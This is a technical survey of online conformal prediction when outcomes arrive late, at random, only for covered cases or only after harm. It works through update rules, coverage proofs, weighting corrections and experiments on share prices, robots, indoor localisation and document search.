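# Online conformal inference when outcomes arrive late, selectively or only after harm

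## 2021: updating prediction sets when every outcome is seen at once

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn a predictive model's single answer, such as tomorrow's temperature or the animal in a photograph, into a set of possible answers. The methods limit how often these sets leave out the true answer. Vladimir Vovk and co-workers began developing these methods in the late 1990s, mainly for data whose order carries no information. Online conformal inference, which dates from 2021, handles data that arrive one at a time and whose patterns may change over time. It compares each set with the outcome, then makes the next set slightly larger or smaller.

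The comparison requires an outcome, and the 2021 theory assumed that each outcome arrives before the next prediction. This assumption often fails. A bank that blocks a card payment may never learn whether the payment was legitimate, and a forecaster must wait four weeks to check a four-week forecast. Researchers have since dropped the assumption in several ways, nearly always starting from the same one-line update and the short proof behind it.

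### Scores, thresholds and prediction sets

A score measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction. For a numerical forecast, the score is usually the distance between the candidate and the forecast. For a classifier, it can be one minus the probability that the model gives the candidate. The prediction set contains every candidate whose score is at most a threshold r.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 70% chance of showing a fox, 20% a dog and 10% a cat. The scores are one minus these probabilities, or 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. A threshold r of 0.85 gives the set {fox, dog}, a threshold of 0.95 adds the cat, and a threshold of 0.2 leaves the set empty. Scores lie between 0 and an upper limit B, which is 1 here, so the set contains every possible answer when r is at least B and none when r is below 0.

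Ordinary conformal prediction computes the threshold once, from past cases with known outcomes. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the split version. The analyst fits the model on one half of the data, then computes the score of each true answer in the other half, sorts these scores, and takes the one at a fixed rank as the threshold. With 99 scores and a target miss rate α of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

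This works if the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the hundred is equally likely. Then, ties aside, the new score is equally likely to have any of the hundred ranks, so it falls among the lowest 90 with probability 90%. A poor model produces large scores, which raise the threshold and enlarge the prediction sets, but the miss rate stays at 10%.

Drift violates the argument's only assumption. If the world becomes harder to predict, new scores tend to exceed old ones, and a threshold taken from the old ones is too low. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, showed this on real data by predicting the daily volatility of share prices with sets meant to cover the outcome 90% of the time. For Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, the ordinary method's coverage fell below 90% during the 2008 financial crisis,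 even though it drew its scores from a rolling window of about five years.

Their other case came from the 2020 US presidential election, when *The Washington Post* used a conformal method to predict county vote totals on election night. East coast counties report before west coast ones, and small rural counties before large urban ones, so the reporting order is not random. Gibbs and Candès reproduced the core of this prediction task with about 3,000 counties sorted by time zone. Coverage over the most recent 300 counties dipped deeply around changes in time zone.

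A forecast's own prediction intervals, without a conformal step, can have worse coverage. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, examined the ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 deaths that US health authorities used in their official communications. In California, the nominal 80% intervals contained the true count in two of ten weeks during the winter wave of 2020 to 2021.

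### The update

The remedy of 2021 is to let the threshold move. Let err(t) be 1 if the set in round t misses the true answer and 0 if it contains it. Then

r(t+1) = r(t) + η(err(t) − α),

where η is a fixed step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005. Nine hits undo one miss, so the threshold can hover around a level only if about one round in ten is a miss.

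Gibbs and Candès's version of the rule keeps the ordinary recipe, with its sorted list of past scores, but moves the target miss rate, lowering it after a miss and raising it slightly after a hit. In their paper on PID control, Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that this is a special case of the threshold rule. The score is the lowest quantile level at which the set would have contained the truth, and the threshold is one minus the moving target. A run of misses can push the moving target below zero, which makes the set infinite. Moving the threshold on the scale of the original scores avoids this.

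On the share prices where the fixed method had failed, the moving method's coverage fluctuated no more than it would if misses were independent with a 10% chance each. It also performed well on all twelve stocks that Gibbs and Candès examined. They picked the four in their main comparison because the fixed method clearly failed on them. Their score divided each forecast error by the predicted volatility. When they used the raw error instead, coverage under the same update swung much further from 90%.

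### Proof of the guarantee

The proof takes a few lines and uses no probability. Add up the update over rounds 1 to T. The intermediate thresholds cancel, which leaves

r(T+1) − r(1) = η × the sum of (err(t) − α) over all T rounds.

Divide by ηT:

average error − α = (r(T+1) − r(1)) / (ηT).

The average error is close to the target exactly when the threshold has moved little relative to ηT, so it remains to show that the threshold stays bounded.

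If the threshold r(t) starts between 0 and B, it always stays between −ηα and B + η(1 − α). It rises only after a miss, when the true answer's score is above r(t). No score is above B, so r(t) was below B before the rise, which adds η(1 − α). The threshold falls only after a hit, when the true answer's score is at most r(t). No score is negative, so r(t) was at least 0 before the fall, which subtracts ηα. In terms of sets, the threshold always falls after a full set, which cannot miss, and rises after an empty set, which must miss.

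Since r(1) lies between 0 and B, the distance between r(T+1) and r(1) is at most B + η. Hence

|average error − α| ≤ (B + η) / (ηT).

With B = 1, η = 0.05 and T = 2,000, the right-hand side is 1.05/100 = 0.0105, so for a target of 10%, the share of misses lies between 8.95% and 11.05%. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if an adversary chooses each one after seeing the threshold. Multiplying the bound by T shows that the number of misses is within (B + η)/η = 21 of the target number after any number of rounds.

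The bound is weak for short runs. After 100 rounds it is 0.21, which is too large to be useful for a target of 0.1. With the step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the bound is about 0.1 after 2,000 rounds, as large as the target. Their observed coverage was much closer to the target than that, but this is an empirical result on those data and does not follow from the theorem.

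Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, proved the bound in this threshold form and extended it to steps that shrink over time. The gap is at most (B + η(1)) / (η(T)·T), where η(1) is the first step and η(T) is the last.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound concerns an average over many rounds. It does not limit the chance of a miss in any particular round, and without assumptions about the data, no method can do so with sets of finite size. The problem persists even when the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. For that case, the same 2024 work on step sizes proves that with a fixed score and a constant step, the chance that the next set covers the outcome is exactly 0 infinitely often and exactly 1 infinitely often. The bound still holds because these extremes offset each other in the average.

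When the data are stable, steps that shrink slightly faster than 1/√t let the threshold settle at the right value. However, the worst-case bound on the coverage gap then shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√T, instead of at the rate 1/T, and the threshold adapts slowly if the data shift late. Researchers are still studying how to choose the step size. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several controllers with different settings, on the reasoning that an aggressive one restores coverage quickly but oscillates, while a cautious one can leave a long stretch of undercoverage.

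The bound does not apply to subgroups either. Suppose 80% of cases belong to a group on which the sets miss 2% of the time, and the other 20% to a group on which they miss 42% of the time. The overall miss rate is 10%, so the guarantee still holds. In 2022, Bastani and colleagues worked on an online version with guarantees for subgroups, which the plain update lacks.

The bound does not limit the size of the sets, and keeping them small takes a good model and a good score. A system can hit a 10% miss rate exactly by returning every possible answer in nine rounds out of ten and nothing in the tenth. The update comes close to this behaviour if the step is very large. With B = 1 and η = 10, a miss raises the threshold by 9 and a hit lowers it by 1, so at least eight sets in every ten contain every possible answer. Yet the bound is only 11/(10T), or 0.00055 after 2,000 rounds. A larger step always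 tightens the bound, so the step should not be chosen by the bound alone.

### From misses to general losses

A miss is an all-or-nothing error. Many applications have a graded one, such as the share of tumour pixels that a marked region leaves out. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, put a general loss in the place of the miss:

r(t+1) = r(t) + η(L(t) − α),

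where L(t) is the loss in round t and α is now the average loss that the user accepts. This is online conformal risk control. For losses between 0 and 1 the proof carries over almost word for word. It needs the full set to have a loss of at most α, so that the threshold stops rising above B, and the empty set to have a loss of at least α, so that it stops falling below 0. The bound is again (B + η)/(ηT).

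That argument depends only on the loss at the two extremes of set size, so the loss need not shrink steadily as the set grows. The offline counterpart, which computes one threshold from a batch of past cases, can fail without this steady decrease. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives an example where the loss does not fall steadily with the threshold and the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) later recovered offline guarantees for such losses, provided the algorithm is stable in a suitable sense.

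Feldman and colleagues tested the online rule on video from a moving car. A model estimated the distance of every pixel, and the loss was the share of pixels whose true distance fell outside the interval, with a target of 20%. Over 2,000 test frames, the intervals covered 80.00% of pixels on average, and their average length was 18.04 metres. Intervals that wide may be of little help in deciding whether to brake, and the guarantee does not limit their length.

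The same rule can steer decisions directly, with no prediction set in between. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, used it to tune how strongly a robot avoids pedestrians. (Their control variable runs the other way, with larger values meaning bolder behaviour; the signs below follow the convention that a larger r is more cautious.) A robot cannot always become safe within one time step, so they weakened the condition at the cautious extreme. It is enough that a value r_safe exists such that K rounds in a row at or above it bring the average loss down to α or less. If r(1) starts no more than one step above r_safe, then for any T of at least K

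average loss ≤ α + ((r_safe − r(1))/η + K) / T.

This bound is one-sided, which suits cases where too little harm is not a problem. In the paper's simulation on recorded pedestrian movements, the robot avoided collisions when the step size was large enough, but with a step size near zero it adapted too slowly and hit pedestrians. Bounding the long-run average does not rule out a collision in the first minute.

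### One bit per round, in every round

The update needs only one bit of feedback, which is whether the prediction set contained the true answer. It does not need the answer itself or its score. The general version needs only the loss of the action taken, not the losses that other actions would have produced. This is called bandit feedback in online learning. The offline method for decisions needs more information, because it must evaluate what the loss would have been at other settings.

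But the update needs a correct bit every time. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) studies what happens when some bits are wrong. If each bit flips independently with probability p and the sets truly miss at rate m, the reported miss rate is m(1 − p) + (1 − m)p, and the update pushes this reported rate towards α. For α = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the true rate ends up near 5.6%. Once p exceeds 0.1, even full sets produce more reported misses than the target allows, and the threshold climbs without end. Wang and colleagues likewise found that the sets grew as p increased on a standard image-classification task.

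One of their repairs follows directly from the proof. When the threshold is at or above B, the set contains every answer and cannot miss; when it is below 0, the set is empty and must miss. In both cases the method knows whether the set missed without a report, so it ignores any report and uses the known value. It can do the same when a report never arrives, although a set that contains every answer is uninformative as a prediction.

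For rounds with ordinary sets, a missing bit weakens the guarantee. The simplest response is to leave the threshold unchanged whenever no outcome arrives. The proof then covers only the observed rounds. If there are N of them, their average error is within (B + η)/(ηN) of the target, but nothing limits the misses in the unobserved rounds. If outcomes tend to arrive for easy cases and not for hard ones, the observed miss rate will be 10% while the true rate is far higher.

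### Making seen cases stand in for unseen ones

A standard correction from survey statistics is inverse probability weighting, which divides each observed outcome by the probability of observing it. Suppose that of 1,000 cases, 800 are routine, with a miss rate of 5%, and 200 are hard, with a miss rate of 30%. That makes 40 + 60 = 100 misses, a true rate of 10%. Outcomes arrive for half of the routine cases and a tenth of the hard ones.

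On average, the analyst sees 400 routine cases with 20 misses and 20 hard cases with 6. The raw miss rate is 26/420, or 6.2%, well below the true rate of 10%. With weights, each routine miss counts as 1/0.5 = 2 and each hard miss as 1/0.1 = 10. The weighted total is 40 + 60 = 100 misses out of 1,000 cases, which gives an estimate of 10%.

The correction is right on average but can be far off in a single sample. The estimate would have been 8% if the analyst had seen 4 hard misses, and 12% if the analyst had seen 8. Small probabilities of seeing an outcome make these errors larger, and the method can't be used when a probability is zero, because no observed case can stand in for those that never appear. The method also requires that the chance of seeing an outcome not depend on the outcome itself, though it may depend on anything known beforehand, such as whether the case is hard. If misses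 are seen less often than hits among otherwise identical cases, the weights are wrong, and the analyst may be unable to detect this from the observed data.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, brought the weights into the threshold update. If p(t) is the probability of seeing the outcome in round t, the threshold stays put when no outcome arrives, and otherwise

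r(t+1) = r(t) + (η / p(t)) (err(t) − α).

With η = 0.05, α = 0.1 and p = 0.1, an observed miss raises the threshold by 0.45, where the ordinary rule would raise it by 0.045. On average only one miss in ten is observed, so the expected movement is the same. Zhao and colleagues compared the update with and without the division by p on Amazon share prices, with one outcome in ten revealed. At the largest base step they tried, coverage was comparable, but the larger jumps from dividing by p made the intervals much wider. Smaller base steps kept the intervals narrow and coverage near the target.

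### Regret, a different yardstick

Much of the work on partial feedback measures success by regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single threshold in hindsight. The loss is usually the quantile loss, which for a true score s equals (1 − α)(s − r) if the threshold r is too low and α(r − s) otherwise. The 2021 update is gradient descent on this loss. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) uses simple constructions to show that neither low regret nor correct coverage implies the other. Adapted to thresholds, suppose the true score is 0.5 in every round. If the threshold approaches 0.5 from below, the regret per round goes to zero but every set misses. If the threshold instead repeats a cycle of nine rounds at 1 and one round at 0, the miss rate is exactly on target for α = 0.1, but regret keeps growing by 0.09 per round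 on average. A regret bound for a setting with hidden outcomes therefore doesn't limit the miss rate without a separate argument.

### How feedback fails

Gibbs and Candès noted at the end of their paper that outcomes often arrive late or in batches, but left that case open. Delay is one of several ways a system can lack timely feedback, and these differ in what the system observes.

| Outcome arrives | What reaches the system | Example |
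|---|---|---|
| At random | Each outcome at once or never, with some probability | A robot learns a wiping task from a person who gives corrections only now and then (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Only when the set is right | The true answer if the set contains it, otherwise only the fact of the miss (semi-bandit feedback) | A laboratory tests a swab against a panel of respiratory viruses; a virus outside the panel stays unidentified |
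| Only for answered cases | Outcomes of cases that the system answered or let through | Cardholders dispute fraudulent payments that their bank approved; a payment that the bank blocked leads to no dispute |
| Only for declined cases | Outcomes of cases that the system handed to someone else | US postal sorting machines send images of addresses they cannot read to human operators, who type them in |
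| Only after harm | A report when something has gone wrong, otherwise silence | Patients and doctors report suspected side effects of medicines to Britain's Yellow Card scheme |
| Late | Every outcome, but d rounds after the prediction | Four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, as in the PID control study by Angelopoulos and colleagues |

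## 2024 to 2025: outcomes revealed at random

In the mildest kind of missing feedback, chance decides which outcomes arrive. Zhao and colleagues called their weighted update for this case Intermittent Quantile Tracking. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues worked on the same problem at about the same time in *Learning to Localize*, and also wanted prediction sets that grow for harder cases.

Let obs(t) be 1 if the outcome of round t arrives and 0 if it does not. The weighted update then fits on one line:

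r(t+1) = r(t) + (η / p(t)) × obs(t) × (err(t) − α).

The ratio obs(t)/p(t) is 1 on average, so on average the threshold moves exactly as it would with full feedback.

Dividing by p corrects a bias only when p differs between rounds. If p is the same in every round, dividing by it only changes the step size, and the rule is the 2021 update with step η/p, applied to the rounds whose outcomes arrive. In Zhao and colleagues' results on Amazon share prices, with 10% of prices revealed, the weighted rule with a base step of 0.1 and the unweighted rule with a base step of 1.0 both covered 90.3% of outcomes, with the same average interval width to three decimals.

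### Which error rate the bound limits

For a constant step and a constant p, Proposition 1 of Zhao and colleagues reads

|average error − α| ≤ (B + η/p) / (ηT).

As printed, the bound applies to the realised error, which is the share of misses in the user's actual run. With p = 0.1, α = 0.1, B = 1, η = 0.05 and T = 10,000, the right-hand side is 1.5/500 = 0.003, so the number of misses should lie between 970 and 1,030.

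The printed range fails on a simple stream. Suppose the true answer's score is 0.5 in every round and the threshold starts at 0.45. The sets miss until an outcome arrives, which raises the threshold to 0.90. Each later arrival lowers it by 0.05, so after nine of them it is back at 0.45 and the misses resume. Each spell of misses lasts a random number of rounds, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 9.5. A run of 10,000 rounds has about 100 such spells, which produce about 1,000 misses in total, with a standard deviation of about 90. Roughly three runs in four fall outside the printed range.

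The same spread appears on other data. Adding up the updates and rearranging gives

average error − α = (r(T+1) − r(1)) / (ηT) + (1/T) × the sum of (1 − obs(t)/p(t)) (err(t) − α).

The first term is the one from 2021. It obeys the printed bound in every run, because the threshold cannot leave the range from −ηα/p to B + η(1 − α)/p. The sum after it is the luck of the draw. It is zero on average, and for a constant p its contribution to the error rate has a standard deviation of about

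√(α(1 − α)(1 − p) / (pT)) = √(0.09 × 9 / 10,000) = 0.009.

This error is roughly the same size as the one an analyst would make in estimating a 10% rate from a random 1,000 of the 10,000 cases. The step size does not appear in the formula, so tuning it cannot reduce the error. In a single run, a user should expect a miss rate of roughly 8% to 12%, not 9.7% to 10.3%.

The relative gap between the two figures widens with time, because the printed bound shrinks like 1/T and the random variation only like 1/√T. After a million rounds, the bound is 0.00003 and the random variation is 0.0009. The realised rate still converges to the target if p stays above some fixed level, but much more slowly than Proposition 1 implies.

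The proof wrongly averages over which outcomes arrive while holding the whole sequence of hits and misses fixed, as if each outcome still had probability p of arriving. But an arrival moves the threshold and so affects later hits and misses. In the stream above, a hit can directly follow a miss only if the outcome of the miss arrived. Given the full sequence, the probability that this outcome arrived is therefore 1, not 0.1.

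Averaging one round at a time, given only the past, repairs the argument, but the same bound then holds for the expected error rate. Later papers state it this way. Hou, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading*, credit Zhao and colleagues with a bound on the average probability of coverage, where the probability is over the lottery. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, split the error into the same two terms as above and bound its expectation.

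### Share prices and electricity data

Zhao and colleagues tested the update on Amazon and Google share prices and on Elec2, a standard set of electricity market data. The results below are for a simple forecaster that uses the last three values, with a target of 90% and a step of 0.1 times the largest recent score. Widths are in each dataset's units.

| Data | Labels seen | Weighted: coverage | Weighted: mean width | Unweighted: coverage | Unweighted: mean width |
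|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 90.3% | 47.5 | 87.6% | 16.9 |
| Amazon | 50% | 89.6% | 19.9 | 89.1% | 17.5 |
| Amazon | 90% | 89.4% | 18.0 | 89.4% | 17.7 |
| Google | 10% | 92.5% | 87.8 | 91.0% | 24.3 |
| Google | 50% | 90.5% | 25.7 | 90.5% | 22.0 |
| Google | 90% | 89.8% | 21.6 | 89.7% | 21.1 |
| Elec2 | 10% | 91.8% | 0.120 | 89.7% | 0.091 |
| Elec2 | 50% | 89.6% | 0.101 | 89.5% | 0.093 |
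| Elec2 | 90% | 90.2% | 0.098 | 90.0% | 0.096 |

Coverage stayed near the target even when only one label in ten was revealed. But on the Google data, the weighted intervals were more than three times as wide as the unweighted ones, although the unweighted rule already covered 91%. Because p was constant in each test, the table effectively compares two step sizes, and the smaller one was often the better choice in these tests.

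Very small steps cause the opposite problem. One experiment on the Google data used a transformer (a type of neural network) as the forecaster, with 10% of labels revealed and a base step of 0.01. The unweighted rule covered only 23.4% of outcomes, and its longest run of misses averaged 873 rounds. The weighted rule, whose effective step was ten times larger, covered 79.3%.

All these figures are averages over five draws of the lottery, so they hide most of the spread between single runs.

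### A robot that asks for help

Zhao and colleagues built the update into ConformalDAgger, an imitation learning method for robots. It extends DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which an expert supplies the right actions for situations the robot has reached, and the robot retrains on the enlarged dataset. In ConformalDAgger, the robot puts an interval around each action it plans, and this interval is meant to contain the action the expert would take. When the interval is wide, the robot signals the expert to take over, and the expert's action becomes the label for the threshold update.

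In a simulation, a robot carried a cup to a goal, and the expert also corrected it at random in 20% of steps. With ConformalDAgger, the share of steps with an intervention rose from about 20% to about 60% when the expert switched to a different goal. It stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger, which requests help when the predictions from several copies of the robot's model differ. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 40% and settled at 20%, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 100% and settled at 40%. When the expert did not change goals, the methods performed about equally well.

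The final 20% shows how little a long-run guarantee ensures when the threshold restarts in every episode and each attempt at the task lasts at most 100 steps. More feedback did not always help. When an unchanging expert corrected 50% or 90% of steps, the intervals became too narrow and missed more often than intended.

The hardware test used a robot arm that wiped a marker line off a whiteboard. The expert first gave 50 demonstrations with straight strokes and later switched to a zigzag. The robot requested up to about 35 time steps of help when the expert switched, and far less when the expert kept to straight strokes. After retraining, its zigzag was more distinct than those learned by the rival methods EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger.

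### Three conditions on the lottery

The weighting works only if p(t) is known. It was known in the hardware test because the interface prompted the expert at random with 20% probability. When a person interrupts whenever they like, the corresponding probability is unknown.

A wrong value of p harms the long-run average when the true p varies. If the true and assumed values are both constant, it does no harm, because the mistake again only rescales the step. In the earlier example, there are 40 misses in 800 routine cases and 60 in 200 hard ones, and a tenth of the hard outcomes arrive. If the system uses a fifth instead of a tenth, it gives each hard outcome that arrives half the proper weight. The weighted miss rate is then (40 + 30)/(800 + 100), or 7.8%, so the update lowers the threshold even though the true rate of 10% is already on target.

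The probability must also be above zero in every round, and a robot that asks only when it is uncertain can easily violate this. The arm in the hardware test asked whenever its interval was larger than a cutoff of 0.07, and never otherwise. Suppose such a robot got no other feedback, and the width of its intervals depended only on the threshold. Hits would narrow the intervals until they fell below the cutoff. No outcomes would arrive after that, so the threshold would stay fixed even if the expert changed strategy and every later interval missed.

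The random prompts prevent this. They make p equal to 0.2 below the cutoff. Above it, the robot always asks, so p is 1. A miss revealed below the cutoff counts five times, and enough of these misses push the intervals past the cutoff, where the robot starts to ask. Below the cutoff, the method is valid only because of the prompts, which stand in for an expert who steps in without being asked.

Hou and colleagues avoid the sharp drop to zero by making the probability of requesting feedback rise smoothly with the size of the prediction set. They studied a small processor near the user that has too little time to solve large systems of linear equations exactly. It returns a set of plausible solutions and may then send the problem to a cloud server for the exact one. Across 5,000 problems with 500 to 1,000 unknowns, this rule used about 40% less cloud feedback than checking every answer, while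 keeping the sets similar in size and coverage at the 90% target. Without the online update, the solver's sets always contained the solution but were much larger.

With the smooth curve, though, the probability of checking the set approaches zero as the set shrinks towards a single point, so Hou and colleagues had to assume a fixed positive minimum for p to obtain their guarantee. A designer can enforce this minimum by adding a small rate of random checks, the same solution used for the robot.

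A very low floor allows very large jumps in the threshold. With η = 0.05 and p = 0.001, one observed miss raises the threshold by 45, although all scores lie between 0 and 1. If outcomes otherwise arrive half the time, each observed hit lowers the threshold by only 0.01. The system then returns every possible answer until more than 4,000 further hits have been observed.

Finally, the chance that an outcome is revealed may depend on the input and the past, but not on the current outcome. Suppose 10% of hits are revealed but only 5% of misses, while the system uses p = 0.1 for both. The update then settles where 10% of the observed outcomes are misses, but the true miss rate is 18%. Other methods are needed when the chance of being revealed depends on the outcome.

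### Prior knowledge about the scores

The updates described so far use only data from the stream. The user often knows more, for example from an earlier deployment in which most scores were near 0.1. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, built such knowledge into the weighted update. Their method does not control which outcomes are checked. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, call its checking probabilities exogenous, meaning that they are set outside the method.

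The user states the prior knowledge as a probability distribution over scores between 0 and B. Let F(r) be the share of this distribution at or below r, and let M(r) = F(r) + σr, where σ is a positive constant. The update applies the usual step to M(r) instead of r:

M(r(t+1)) = M(r(t)) + (η / p(t)) × obs(t) × (err(t) − α).

It then solves for the new threshold. This is a form of mirror descent, an optimisation method that updates a transformed copy of the variable.

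F is steep where the prior puts a high density of scores, so the threshold moves slowly there and quickly elsewhere. With σ = 1, a step of 0.045 moves the threshold by about 0.009 where the prior density is 4, and by 0.045 where it is zero. A flat prior has the same density everywhere between 0 and B, so within that range the update is the ordinary one with a different step size.

For a constant step and a constant p, the coverage theorem of Wang and colleagues limits the expected gap to

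(LB + Lη/(μp)) / (ηT),

where L is the greatest slope of M and μ the smallest. With σ = 1 and a prior density between 0 and 4, L is 5 and μ is 1. In the case worked above the bound is then 7.5/500 = 0.015, five times the figure for the plain update. Most of the difference is slack in the theorem. The 2021 argument applied directly to M(r) shows that M cannot move by more than 1 + σB + η/p in total, which gives 2.5/500 = 0.005.

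Wang and colleagues describe the guarantee as deterministic, but when outcomes are hidden, their theorem covers only the expected error rate. The actual error rate can still differ from it by chance, as it can with the plain update.

They also proved a regret bound, and the choice of step size involves a trade-off between regret and coverage. If the step shrinks like 1/t^β, with β between 0 and 1, the bound on the expected coverage gap shrinks like 1/T^(1 − β) and the bound on total regret grows like T^max(β, 1 − β). A constant step (β = 0) gives the fastest rate for coverage but no useful limit on regret. With β = 1/2, the coverage bound shrinks like 1/√T and the regret bound grows like √T. A good prior can lower the constant in the regret bound but does not change these rates.

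Wang and colleagues tested the mirror method on locating a device indoors from the signal strengths of 520 wireless access points. The training data had 1,000 samples from one building, 2,000 from another and 8,000 from a third, and the true position was revealed with probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. Over 2,400 rounds, the method's miss rate converged to the 10% target. Its total quantile loss was lower than the plain weighted update's, but they only plotted the difference and did not report its size.

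The method closest to the mirror method in performance was a Bayesian one that also uses a prior but stores every past score and solves an optimisation problem in each round. The mirror method needs only the current threshold and one bit of feedback. The Bayesian method had a similar loss, and its miss rate ended above the target. With these probabilities, however, the random choice of which outcomes are revealed is enough to move a single run's final miss rate by about one percentage point, so one run cannot distinguish methods whose miss rates differ by less.

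In this test, unlike the share-price tests, the reveal probabilities varied. The building with the weakest model accounted for about a third of the cases but more than half of the revealed outcomes. An unweighted update would have tuned its threshold mainly to that building. Wang and colleagues did not include an unweighted update in the comparison, so their results do not show how much the weights contributed.

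## 2024 to 2026: labels seen only when the prediction set contains them

In document search, the labels a system receives depend on the list it returns. The user points to the right document if the list contains it, and otherwise can only report that the search failed. Ge, Bastani and Bastani studied this situation, known as semi-bandit feedback, in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2024).

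Inverse probability weighting cannot correct for this, because a right document whose score is above the threshold r has no chance of being seen.

### Recalibration on seen labels alone

Suppose the scores of the right documents are uniform between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.9 covers 90% of searches. After a large batch of searches, an analyst collects the documents that users pointed out and takes the 90% quantile of their scores as the new threshold. Users never saw documents with scores above 0.9, so the collected scores lie between 0 and 0.9 and the new threshold is 0.81. The next batch contains only scores up to 0.81 and gives a threshold of 0.729.

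Coverage equals the threshold in this example, so it falls from 0.9 to 0.81 to 0.729, and after five recalibrations it is 0.53. The analyst gets no warning from the seen labels, since each new threshold covers exactly 90% of them.

The analyst can correct this by counting the misses. With a threshold of 0.9, a batch of 1,000 searches yields about 900 labels and 100 reports of a miss. The 100 missing scores are unknown, but each is above 0.9, so the analyst ranks them above all the others. The 900th smallest of the 1,000 scores is still about 0.9, so the threshold stays where it is.

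The repair finds the right threshold only if the current one is high enough. At a threshold of 0.729, about 271 of the 1,000 searches fail and the 900th smallest score is among the missing scores, so the analyst can tell that the threshold must rise but not by how much.

### What the hidden labels make hard

The basic update from 2021 uses only whether the prediction set contained the label, which users report in every round. It does not depend on how far outside the set a missed label fell, so its long-run coverage guarantee still holds. After a miss, the size of the quantile loss is unknown, but the update needs only the slope, which is still known.

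So methods can still achieve the right long-run miss rate with semi-bandit feedback, but finding the smallest sets that do so is harder. Let r* be the lowest threshold at which the chance of a miss is at most α. With a constant step size, the threshold keeps moving around r*, and a badly chosen step size moves it far above and below. To settle at r* quickly, a method needs information about the distribution of scores near r*, but it can't observe those scores when the threshold is too low.

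### Approaching the right threshold from above

Ge and colleagues assume that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. (In their notation a larger threshold means a smaller set; the description below reverses this.) Their algorithm starts with a full set, so the first label is sure to arrive. Each round then has four steps:

1. After a hit, record the true answer's score. After a miss, record the current threshold in its place.
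2. For each candidate threshold r, estimate the miss rate as the share of recorded values at or above r.
3. Add a safety margin of √(ln T / t) to each estimate, where t is the number of rounds so far.
4. Move to the lowest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is at most α, but never move up.

The margin comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how far the share of observed scores above a threshold can differ from the true share, for all thresholds at once. With this margin, the bound holds in all T rounds with probability at least 1 − 2/T.

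As long as it holds, the threshold never falls below r*, by induction. If the current threshold is at or above r*, every missing score is above it, and so above every candidate between r* and the current threshold. Evaluating such a candidate requires only the number of scores above it, which hits and misses together give exactly. The estimate is therefore as good as with full feedback, and the next threshold is also at or above r*. If the algorithm started with small sets, the argument would fail at the first step.

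This caution makes the prediction sets larger than they need to be. For α = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the margin is √(9.21/t), which exceeds 0.1 until round 921, and until then the algorithm returns every possible answer. By the last round the margin has shrunk to 0.03, so the target miss rate is still only about 7%. Over the whole run the algorithm misses in about 5% of rounds, half the rate the user allowed.

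The regret bound takes a similar time to become useful. Ge and colleagues measure loss as a function of the miss rate at the chosen threshold. If K is the fastest rate at which the loss can change and φ is its largest value, the expected regret is at most

K(2 ln T + 4√(T ln T) + 1) + 4φ.

If the loss is the distance between actual and desired coverage, K is 1. After 10,000 rounds, the terms in brackets come to about 1,230, or 0.12 per round. A system that always returns every answer has a loss of only 0.10 per round, so the bound does not yet rule out that behavior. After a million rounds, the bound falls to about 0.015 per round. The theorem does not apply when the loss is the number of answers in the set, because this number can jump at a particular threshold.

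### Images, passages and auctions

Ge and colleagues tested the algorithm on three tasks with a coverage target of 90%, each with 10,000 rounds and five runs. The first was to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and the second was to find the passage that answers a question among 50 irrelevant ones. In the third, simulated from eBay bids, a seller announces a minimum price and sees only the bids that reach it. The seller wants the highest minimum at which the item still sells 90% of the time. A higher minimum corresponds to a smaller prediction set.

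The algorithm reached the coverage target in all three tasks, and its threshold never dropped below r*. A greedy version without the margin fell short of the target in all three, as did Gibbs and Candès's version of the basic update. Their version uses a sorted list of past scores to turn a moving target into a threshold, and in these tasks the list received only the scores of labels that arrived.

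That failure is consistent with the 2021 bound, which holds for any list, however biased, as long as the system returns a full set when the moving target falls below zero. But the bound can be loose, and with a step of 0.001 it allows a coverage gap of 0.1 after 10,000 rounds.

The threshold rule with shrinking steps, which uses no list, reached the target in all three tasks from the one-bit reports alone. It approached r* more slowly because its steps ignored the scale of the scores. In the version tested, the step in round t was 1/t^0.6. Over 10,000 rounds, hits can lower the threshold by about 10 units in total, which is ample for a probability but very little for a price in the hundreds of dollars.

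The regret figures in these tests depend heavily on the loss, which weights a percentage point of undercoverage 100 times as much as a point of overcoverage. Returning every answer in all 10,000 rounds gives a total loss of 100, while steady coverage of 85% gives 5,000. The algorithm had the lowest regret in every task, but large gaps in regret reflect undercoverage much more than the size of the sets.

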